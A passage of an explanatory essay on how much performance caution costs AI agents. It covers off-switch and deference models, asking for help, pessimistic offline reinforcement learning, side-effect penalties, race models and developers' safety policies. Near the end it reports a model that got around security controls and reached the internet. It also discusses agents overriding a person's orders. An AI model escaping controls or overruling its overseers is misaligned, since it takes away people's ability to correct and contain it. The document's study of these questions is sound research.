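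Nobody seems to have measured the burden a question puts on a real supervisor in units that can be compared with the value of the answer. An agent that knew the burden could ask only when the expected benefit was greater, but it would have to use its credences to estimate that benefit, and maximin and the agreement restriction were meant to avoid relying on credences.

### When the person makes mistakes

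People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), so she errs more often when b is larger or U is closer to zero. With b = 2, the forester would wrongly stop the agent from clearing about 5% of the time if she meant tree count and about 8% of the time if she meant native species. Waiting for her permission to clear would then be worth 5.23 points, compared with 5.54 for clearing without asking. Waiting for permission to plant would be worth 5.92, compared with 2.90 for planting without asking. The agent should therefore consult her about planting but not about clearing.

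If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the probability that the person allows the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, overruled it just as often. Waiting is worthwhile if the agent is unsure and her choices are informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

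A designer could make an agent more willing to defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this lowered the value the agent produced, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. Even an agent that always asks has to decide which action to propose, and it chooses badly if it is too uncertain.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare two robots that receive an order from a person at every step. One obeys the order literally, while the other treats it as evidence of what the person wants and does what seems best given that evidence. The researchers prove that the second robot never does worse on average than the first, provided its model of the person is correct. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

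Suppose that 60% of the time the forester orders the best action for the goal she meant, and otherwise she orders one of the other two at random.

| Agent | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Clears without asking | 5.54 |
| Obeys her literally | 4.88 |
| Treats her order as evidence | 5.98 |

Literal obedience beats clearing without asking only if she is right more than about 69% of the time. The third agent does better because it follows her when she says to plant or clear, but clears when she tells it to do nothing. It treats that order as a mistake because doing nothing is not the best action under any of its interpretations or any weighting of them.

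This is alarming if she meant "do not touch" and that interpretation is not on the agent's list, because the agent would then override her order however often she repeated it. Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulations where ten features of each action determined its value. Robots that left out some features could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. An agent that might overrule people therefore needs a long list of interpretations, although this makes paralysis more likely under maximin.

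They also suggest a way to detect a missing feature. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys but also checks whether it would have obeyed each order if it had seen no others. A robot with the right features almost always would have, so if the share of such orders is low, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this did better than trusting the model when it was faulty, and no worse in the long run when it was right.

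In a response to *The Off-Switch Game*, Carey showed that its assurances depend on getting such modelling details right. According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he favours systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. A forest agent built this way would stop when told to, so it would lose value whenever the forester stopped it by mistake.

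### Questions the person cannot answer

So far, the forester has known everything relevant to her answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and an AI assistant has code that might do it. Only the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

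| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code scores −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The expected score is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, so always deferring lowers the score only because she can't see whether the code is old or modern.

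If the agent can tell the forester everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. This could be difficult for an agent with a new world model, because it may observe things she has no words for. If she cannot connect the agent's new categories to anything she cares about, her answer might be little better than a random choice among the three actions. An agent that followed such an answer would score 2.81 on average, about half of what it would get by clearing without asking.

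Garber and colleagues also show that an obvious remedy, giving the person more information, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer to her less often, although it never lowers the best achievable score.

### How many questions are enough

An agent that learns from each answer may need to ask less and less. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, begins with a case where an agent cannot learn without help. One of two actions earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, it can't safely find out by trying them.

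Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what happens. It acts by itself only if every hypothesis it still considers implies that the action is safe. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, but she needs only a small probability of taking the best one. If the agent plans over a horizon of about n steps, its total regret grows no faster than n^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as n^(1/4). With a horizon 10,000 times longer, it would delegate about ten times as many actions, and the bound on its regret per step would be ten times smaller.

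An agent that delegated every action would not get such a bound. If all actions are safe, an advisor who chooses at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and the agent would never improve by always deferring to her. Kosoy's bounds cover finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. They also assume that the agent knows its reward function and is unsure only about how the world and the advisor behave, so they don't directly cover an ambiguous goal.

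In other settings, the agent has to keep asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a high average payoff is not enough. In general, any agent that asks its mentor for help at a falling rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrink to 0 over time.

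In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to agents whose actions permanently change a world with infinitely many possible states. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of steps. The researchers think this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment that it cannot restart.

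Both results rely on the mentor's answer in one situation being a good guide for the agent in similar ones. In the forest, the forester's answer about one stand of oaks would have to hold for another. But a new world model may reveal differences between the stands that matter to her and that she didn't know about when she answered. The agent would then have to ask again.

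## How much performance does pessimism cost in reinforcement learning experiments?

Reinforcement learning researchers have often measured how much performance pessimism gives up, but seldom when the goal is ambiguous. In most of their experiments, the agent knows what earns reward but is unsure how the world will respond, how much reward an action will lead to later, or how to stay within a safety limit. The results therefore apply to ambiguous goals only by analogy. The analogy is weakest where the agent can learn by acting, because moving around soon shows a robot whether a floor is slippery, but planting trees doesn't show an agent what the forester meant.

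Much of the evidence comes from offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, without trying out actions itself. A second line of work is constrained learning, in which the program maximises reward while keeping a separate measure of unwanted effects below a limit.

### How a penalty on unfamiliar actions works

Many programs learn by estimating, for each situation and action, the total reward that will follow. They then favour the action with the highest estimate. In offline learning, that action is often rare in the data, so its estimate is little more than a guess. An offline program can't correct the error by trying the action, and the error spreads because each estimate builds on the estimates for the situations that come next.

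Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training. While the program fits its estimates to the data, the penalty pushes down the estimates of actions the program currently favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. A number α sets its strength. For a single decision, their formula gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α · (π(a)/π_β(a) − 1).

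Here r(a) is the average recorded reward for action a, π(a) is how often the program would choose it, and π_β(a) is how often it occurs in the data. An action loses value if the program would choose it more often than it occurs in the data.

Suppose the forester meant tree count and the agent knows this. Its records show that she cleared dead wood in nine winters out of ten, which reliably scored 6, and planted fast-growing trees in the tenth, which scored 10. With α = 1, the agent's estimate for planting would fall from 10 to 1 if it planted every winter. By its own estimates, the agent does best by planting 28% of the time. The next table gives its true average score in three situations, which differ in the records of planting and in planting's true value.

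| Strength of the penalty | Record 10, truth 10 | Record 10, truth 2 | Record 2, truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| α = 0.5 | 7.84 | 4.16 | 6 |
| α = 1 | 7.12 | 4.88 | 6 |
| α = 10 | 6.47 | 5.53 | 5.67 |
| Agent copies the forester | 6.40 | 5.60 | 5.60 |

If the record is right and planting is the better action, caution lowers return. If one lucky winter inflated the record, caution helps. If planting is poor and the record reflects that, caution does not lower return up to α = 1.8, because the agent clears every winter anyway.

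A stronger penalty moves the agent towards what the forester used to do. More generally, Kumar and colleagues prove that their method maximises the return in a model built from the data, minus α times a measure of how far the agent's behaviour departs from that in the data. They show that the α needed to avoid overestimates shrinks as the dataset grows.

Older methods were far more pessimistic, and some valued an action by the worst return it could lead to. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In Gaskett's milder alternative, the agent is assumed to take the worst action at each later step with some probability p, and the best action otherwise. If the best next action is worth 10 and the worst −8, the next step is valued at 8.2 when p = 0.1 and at −8 when p = 1.

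### Where the estimates are inflated

Kumar and colleagues tested how inflated the estimates can get, using three datasets for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. A common safeguard at the time was to train several estimates and use the lowest, which is maximin over an ensemble. The table shows the value each program predicted for its own behaviour minus the value it achieved.

| Dataset | Lowest of 2 estimates | Lowest of 20 estimates | Conservative Q-Learning | Stricter version |
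|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert data | 3.71 million | 24,050 | −43 | −151 |
| Mixed data | 15 million | 2,470 | −11 | −23 |
| Medium data | 26 trillion | 885,000 | −7 | −157 |

Taking the lowest of 20 estimates still left errors in the thousands or more, presumably because the estimates were wrong in similar ways. Conservative Q-Learning's estimates were slightly too low. The stricter version, which lowers estimates without raising those for actions in the data, underestimated by more.

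On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, a standard program without the penalty scored 1.6, 3.5 and 0.8 on these datasets. With the penalty, the scores were 111.0, 48.6 and 58.0. The penalty did not reduce the return here, because the program without it earned almost none. But an even more cautious method, simply imitating the data, did equally well on the first dataset, scoring 111.9.

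On datasets collected by a robot moving at random, the penalty made little difference. The hopping robot scored 10.8 with it and 11.3 without it, and a simulated running robot scored 35.4 with it and 30.5 without it.

Kumar and colleagues also trained programs on five Atari games, using 1% or 10% of the experience another program had gathered while learning to play. These are the game scores. The version without the penalty is QR-DQN, the standard method they built on.

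| Game | 1% of data, no penalty | 1% of data, penalty | 10% of data, no penalty | 10% of data, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 7.9 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
| Q*bert | 383.6 | 14,012.0 | 7,091.3 | 13,855.6 |
| Seaquest | 672.9 | 779.4 | 2,984.8 | 3,674.1 |
| Asterix | 166.3 | 592.4 | 189.2 | 156.3 |

In Q*bert, the penalty multiplied the score by about 37 with the small dataset and by about 2 with the larger one. In Asterix, it more than tripled the score with the small dataset and lowered it with the larger one. This is roughly what one would expect if the penalty mainly corrects guesses, since more data leaves less to guess. In Seaquest, however, the penalty raised the score by about the same proportion with both datasets.

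The main theoretical case for pessimism rests on the same problem. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split an offline program's shortfall into parts. One is intrinsic uncertainty, which no method can remove because the data contain too little information about the best behaviour. Another is what they call spurious correlation, which arises when a poor option looks good by luck.

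For example, suppose one action has succeeded in 80 of 100 trials, and ten others, each with a true success rate of 30%, have been tried once each. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeded is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and a program that picks the action with the highest average would then choose one of those. If the program subtracts 1/√n from the average of an action with n trials, the good action scores 0.7 and an action that succeeded in its only trial scores 0.

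Jin and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty removes the spurious part. The rest depends only on how well the data cover the best behaviour, even if they cover everything else badly. For a class of problems with a linear structure, they show that no method can improve on this worst case by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem and the number of steps.

### Where the best action is missing from the data

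Several rules share that worst-case guarantee. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study a program that must choose one action using a table of past trials. The program scores each action by its average result plus α/√n, where n is the number of times that action was tried. It is pessimistic if α is negative, uses the averages alone if α is 0, and favours less-tried actions if α is positive. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three versions come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible worst-case regret, provided α isn't too far from zero.

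The rules still behave differently on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many trials of a good action, while the optimistic rule does well if they contain many trials of all the bad actions, so that whatever remains unexplored is good. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any program that performs optimally in one environment must do arbitrarily badly in some other environment, compared with the best possible performance there.

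They do give a reason to prefer pessimism. Suppose the data cover a randomly chosen set of m out of k actions very well and the others hardly at all. The pessimistic rule then has a better regret bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is one half for two actions, two-thirds for three, and over 99% when the data cover five actions out of ten. The result compares bounds, not regret itself, and in their simulations pessimism did better on some problems and optimism on others. It also assumes that the well-covered actions are chosen at random, which would be false if the data came from a forester who had only tried poor methods.

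*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents the simplest case of this kind, in which an agent can pull one of two levers at each of 100 steps. The data contain only pulls of the first lever, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The agent trains a set of reward models, and their predictions are close together for the first lever but about ten times as spread out for the second.

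A cautious agent subtracts λ times this spread from each lever's estimated reward. With a large enough λ, it pulls the first lever forever. If the second lever gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent loses 0.4 per step, or 40 over the whole run. An agent that maximises its average return across the models tries the second lever for a while and then settles on whichever is better. When the second lever is worse, this agent earns slightly less than the cautious one because it spends some steps testing that lever.

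The forest agent could copy this strategy only if somebody scored the forest after each action.

Ni and colleagues extended the idea to 33 standard datasets. Dropping the penalty brought the inflated estimates back, so they replaced it with long simulations. A program that simulates only one step relies almost entirely on its own estimate of everything that follows. If it simulates 256 steps and discounts each later step by 1%, that estimate counts for about 8% of the total, and the rest comes from predicted rewards. Their agent, NEUBAY, typically simulates 64 to 512 steps. It is still somewhat cautious, because it stops a simulation when its models become too uncertain.

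NEUBAY did about as well as the leading cautious methods overall and set new records on seven datasets. It did best on low-quality data, where the recorded behaviour was poor, and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. Versions that simulated only a few steps failed because they severely overestimated their returns. So a designer can avoid some of the performance loss from pessimism, but only by controlling the errors another way.

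### Rankings after heavy tuning

Conservative Q-Learning has done worse in later comparisons. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 programs with ten methods on 114 datasets. Conservative Q-Learning came last of the ten on continuous control, which covers tasks such as moving robot limbs, but third of five on Atari games. Omi and colleagues got similar results with the method's original code, so errors in their own version probably don't explain its poor performance.

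This doesn't show that pessimism is expensive, because most of its rivals were cautious too. They stay close to the data by other means:

| Method | How it stays close to the data | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | Imitates the better part of the data | First on Atari |
| BCQ | Considers only actions similar to those in the data | Simple mazes and data from scripted controllers |
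| IQL | Learns values without ever consulting actions outside the data | Simulated walking robots and data from trained programs |
| ACT | Imitates short sequences of actions | First overall on continuous control |

Plain imitation came second on Atari. It is in one sense the most cautious policy, since it is not designed to improve on the data, yet it scored little or no worse than methods that are. But BCQ, which led on the simple mazes, did badly on Atari. How much performance a given kind of caution gives up depends on the task and on who collected the data.

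Such rankings are also sensitive to training settings and to the choice of datasets. In 92% of method-dataset pairs, results varied more with the training settings than they did by chance between runs. When Omi and colleagues drew random groups of ten continuous-control datasets, a method other than the overall winner came first in about a quarter of the groups. With groups of 20, this happened about 15% of the time. Kumar and colleagues compared methods on more than 20 datasets, but they used previously published scores for the rival methods.

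*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves out Conservative Q-Learning because "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity". The strongest existing methods in the paper are IQL and ReBRAC. ReBRAC adds a term that rewards the program for choosing actions like those in the data. The paper's new method, which combines the two, had a performance curve entirely above ReBRAC's on six of nine datasets and above IQL's on seven.

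ReBRAC can apply one penalty to the choice of actions and another to the value estimates. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) describes the action penalty as generally far more important, and tries six strengths for it, from 0.003 to 1, before trying any penalty on the estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) sets the penalty on the estimates to zero because it has little effect, and tunes the action penalty separately for each environment.

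Researchers have also tried to make the value penalty less severe. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) have the program learn from longer stretches of recorded behaviour instead of single steps, which keeps its estimates closer to the true value of that behaviour. They report that this method reduces excessive pessimism and consistently beats single-step methods on a standard benchmark. They also prove that the learned behaviour is at least as good as the recorded behaviour.

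In many of these comparisons, tuning hides part of the performance lost to pessimism. Omi and colleagues, for instance, ran up to about 200 settings for each pair and scored every trained program over 100 episodes in the simulator. The best scores therefore come from levels of caution chosen after seeing the results. The designers of an agent with an ambiguous goal would have no such score to tune against, so they would have to set α in advance.

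### Limits on cost

A constrained learner receives two signals, a reward and a cost, and maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the agent's cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d.

The agreement restriction is a constrained problem of this kind, with a limit of zero on the expected loss under every interpretation. In the forest, an agent that may choose by lottery then has a best expected score of 4.66. Suppose the designer allows an expected loss of d points on soil, with the other limits unchanged:

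| Loss allowed on soil | Probability of clearing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.54 |

Each point allowed on soil adds 0.88 points to the agent's expected score, until it reaches the 5.54 it would get with no limits. If the agent has to pick a single action, it scores 0 below a limit of 1 and 5.54 once the limit reaches 1, so a small change in a limit can leave the score unchanged or remove all of it.

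The best-known test bed for constrained learning is Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal, and incur a cost for touching hazards. Agents trained without a limit on this cost tend to earn more reward but also incur more cost, so methods can't be compared by reward alone. How much reward agents lose under a limit depends on how strict it is and how often hazards lie on the most rewarding route.

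When a goal is ambiguous, the hardest part is knowing what to limit, and such experiments leave that out. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that listing every constraint is difficult in the same way as specifying a reward. Their agent uses a general penalty instead.

### Side effects in the Game of Life

Turner and colleagues tested Attainable Utility Preservation in a game called SafeLife. The method penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. SafeLife takes place on a large grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs them.

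This version of the method uses a single extra goal, whereas the earlier version used many random goals in tiny worlds. The agent first explores at random, and a neural network learns to compress what the agent sees into one number, which becomes the reward for the extra goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard learning method.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
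|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced reward on only one of the four tasks. In a separate sweep of settings on the easiest building task, the default agent earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects.

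Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have raised reward by guiding their agents, which were still learning, towards useful behaviour. After the penalty took effect, their agent learned faster than PPO had. An agent that had already found the best possible policy could only lose reward by taking on a second objective. Guiding learning is a different benefit from correcting inflated estimates, and it may not appear elsewhere. The researchers also tested the agents in the same worlds they trained in.

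The agent lost little performance only when the penalty was mild. In the easiest building task, the default penalty strength was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher strengths it stopped moving. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than the main method on two of the tasks, but it reduced reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually got no reward, because the world kept changing whatever it did.

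### Uncertain rewards

The experiments most similar to the forest example are those in which the agent is unsure what earns reward. Some use reward models, programs that learn from people's judgements to predict how they would score an outcome. An agent that searches hard for a high score will tend to find outcomes that the model overrates. A cautious designer can train several models and give each outcome the lowest of their scores.

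Suppose three models score woodland plan A at 6, 7 and 6, and plan B at 16, 3 and 2, while the forester would really give A 6.5 and B 2.5. Using the first model alone, or the average of the three (6.33 against 7), leads to the worse plan, B. Comparing the plans by their lowest scores leads to A, which raises the true result from 2.5 to 6.5. But if the first model was right and the other two had not been trained on plans like B, the same rule would give up about ten points. The rule also fails if all the models share an error, as the value estimates for the hopping robot seem to have done.

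In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) measured how much performance this kind of caution gives up while an agent is still learning its goal. The method extends the one used for the Lavaland robot. A robot crosses a 12 × 12 grid whose cells have several features of unknown value. It asks which of several candidate reward functions produces the best behaviour, and updates its beliefs after each answer.

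Liampas compared a planner that maximised the average reward with four cautious ones. Two subtracted the reward's variance across the candidate goals, weighted by 1 or by 100. The other two planned for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled candidates. While the robot was unsure of the goal, caution made it take very safe routes that earned much less reward. With the stricter planners, it tended to stay near its starting point. The variance planner with a weight of 1 did best of the four, with the least loss of reward and the least uncertainty.

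In the forest table, the size of the multiplier determines whether the agent acts. Weighted by the agent's credences, the variance of the score is 0.67 for clearing, 76.59 for planting and 0 for doing nothing. With a multiplier of 1, clearing is worth 5.54 − 0.67 = 4.87, so the agent clears. With a multiplier of 100, clearing is worth about −61, so the agent does nothing. The agent switches from clearing to doing nothing at a multiplier of about 8.3.

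Liampas also warns that a large multiplier can make an agent choose a harmful action because its result is certain. An action that lost 10 points under every interpretation would have no variance, so it would score −10. If the forest agent had to act, it would prefer that action to clearing.

In these experiments, most of the performance loss from caution disappeared abruptly once the robot had learned the goal. It identified the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, depending on how Liampas grouped the questions, or about 40 when new features appeared along the way. Until then, the cautious robot's reward was roughly half as uncertain as that of the robot that maximised the average.

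The answers came from a program that already knew the true reward function. A person would have to judge each candidate by watching the behaviour it produces, and Liampas expects people to find this hard.

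## Does competition push developers to drop costly safeguards?

Suppose two companies sell agents that look after woodland. One company's agent follows maximin and does nothing. The other's maximises expected score and clears the dead wood, which is worth 5.54 points on average to the forester, so she hires it. To win her business, the first company has to drop its rule, as does any other company that still has one. The pressure to do so grows with the performance lost to caution, which varied widely in the reinforcement learning experiments.

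This is not much of a worry when the buyer bears the harm. If the agent misreads the goal, the forester herself loses a point on soil, and with these numbers she is right to want the wood cleared. The argument is more troubling when the harm falls on people who had no say in the purchase, such as a village below the slope, because a company that drops its rule then keeps the gain and passes on much of the harm.

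### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this second situation as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

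A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is the point where no team gains by changing its own safety level. It is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which is a loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

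s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses the highest safety level s at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the second team s(1 − e), which is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.25 chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

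These are the probabilities of disaster when µ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Risk generally rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, to the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, how much they know. But with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56%, when each team knows only its own, to 42%. Adding teams can also lower the risk when µ is large and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and five teams are rarely all weak.

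In every case the most capable team wins, as it would have if everyone had chosen complete safety, so the race only adds risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before it knows its capability. With two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 and public capabilities, the payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.50 if both were completely safe. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams.

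### The assumptions behind it

The result depends mainly on the assumptions that safety slows a team down and that the team cares who wins. A team that doesn't care who wins (e = 0) has no reason to cut its precautions, because a disaster would hurt it but a rival's success wouldn't. The model also has only one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once, with no customers, courts or later rounds. Real companies release one AI system after another, and several can profit at once.

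*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In each round, unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps and safe development moves it one. After a hidden number of rounds, the company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may then suffer a setback. The more often it chose unsafe development, the more likely the setback is. Each company also earns a small amount every round, and earns more if it chose unsafe development.

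*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. Let p be the chance that a winner that was always unsafe loses everything. A company's average payoffs are then:

| p | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 |
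| 0.70 | 59 | 36.5 | 5.4 | 20.4 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Below p = 0.515, each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Above 0.921, each does better by being safe. In between, each does best by copying the other, so two companies that expect each other to be safe will stay safe. The researchers chose the payoffs, so the thresholds are not evidence about real companies, but the middle range shows that competition need not drive companies to be unsafe.

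### What developers have done

The company policies and statements discussed below concern safeguards such as monitoring and pauses in training. None describes an AI system that applies maximin or the agreement restriction to interpretations of its goal, so they are only indirect evidence about what would happen to a cautious rule.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of a company loosening a commitment because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced that version on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition"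 and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so expecting competition was enough for it to change the policy.

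Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the race model with public capabilities, where the leader's safety depends on its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until it matches their precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, includes a similar strategy, in which a team starts out safe and stays safe only while every other team does.

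Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to drop safeguards is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. It also plans to keep some protections whatever others do, including its safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the change, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post concedes that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If the post is right, the promise was always weaker than it looked, and readers could not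 have used it to predict how the company would behave under pressure.

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may similarly change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's, so that developer's safeguards would set a lower limit on OpenAI's. The clause permits an adjustment but isn't evidence that OpenAI has made one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

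Both companies have also slowed down when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. In the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

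On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security work, though smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market 11 days earlier, so one might have expected strong pressure to move quickly.

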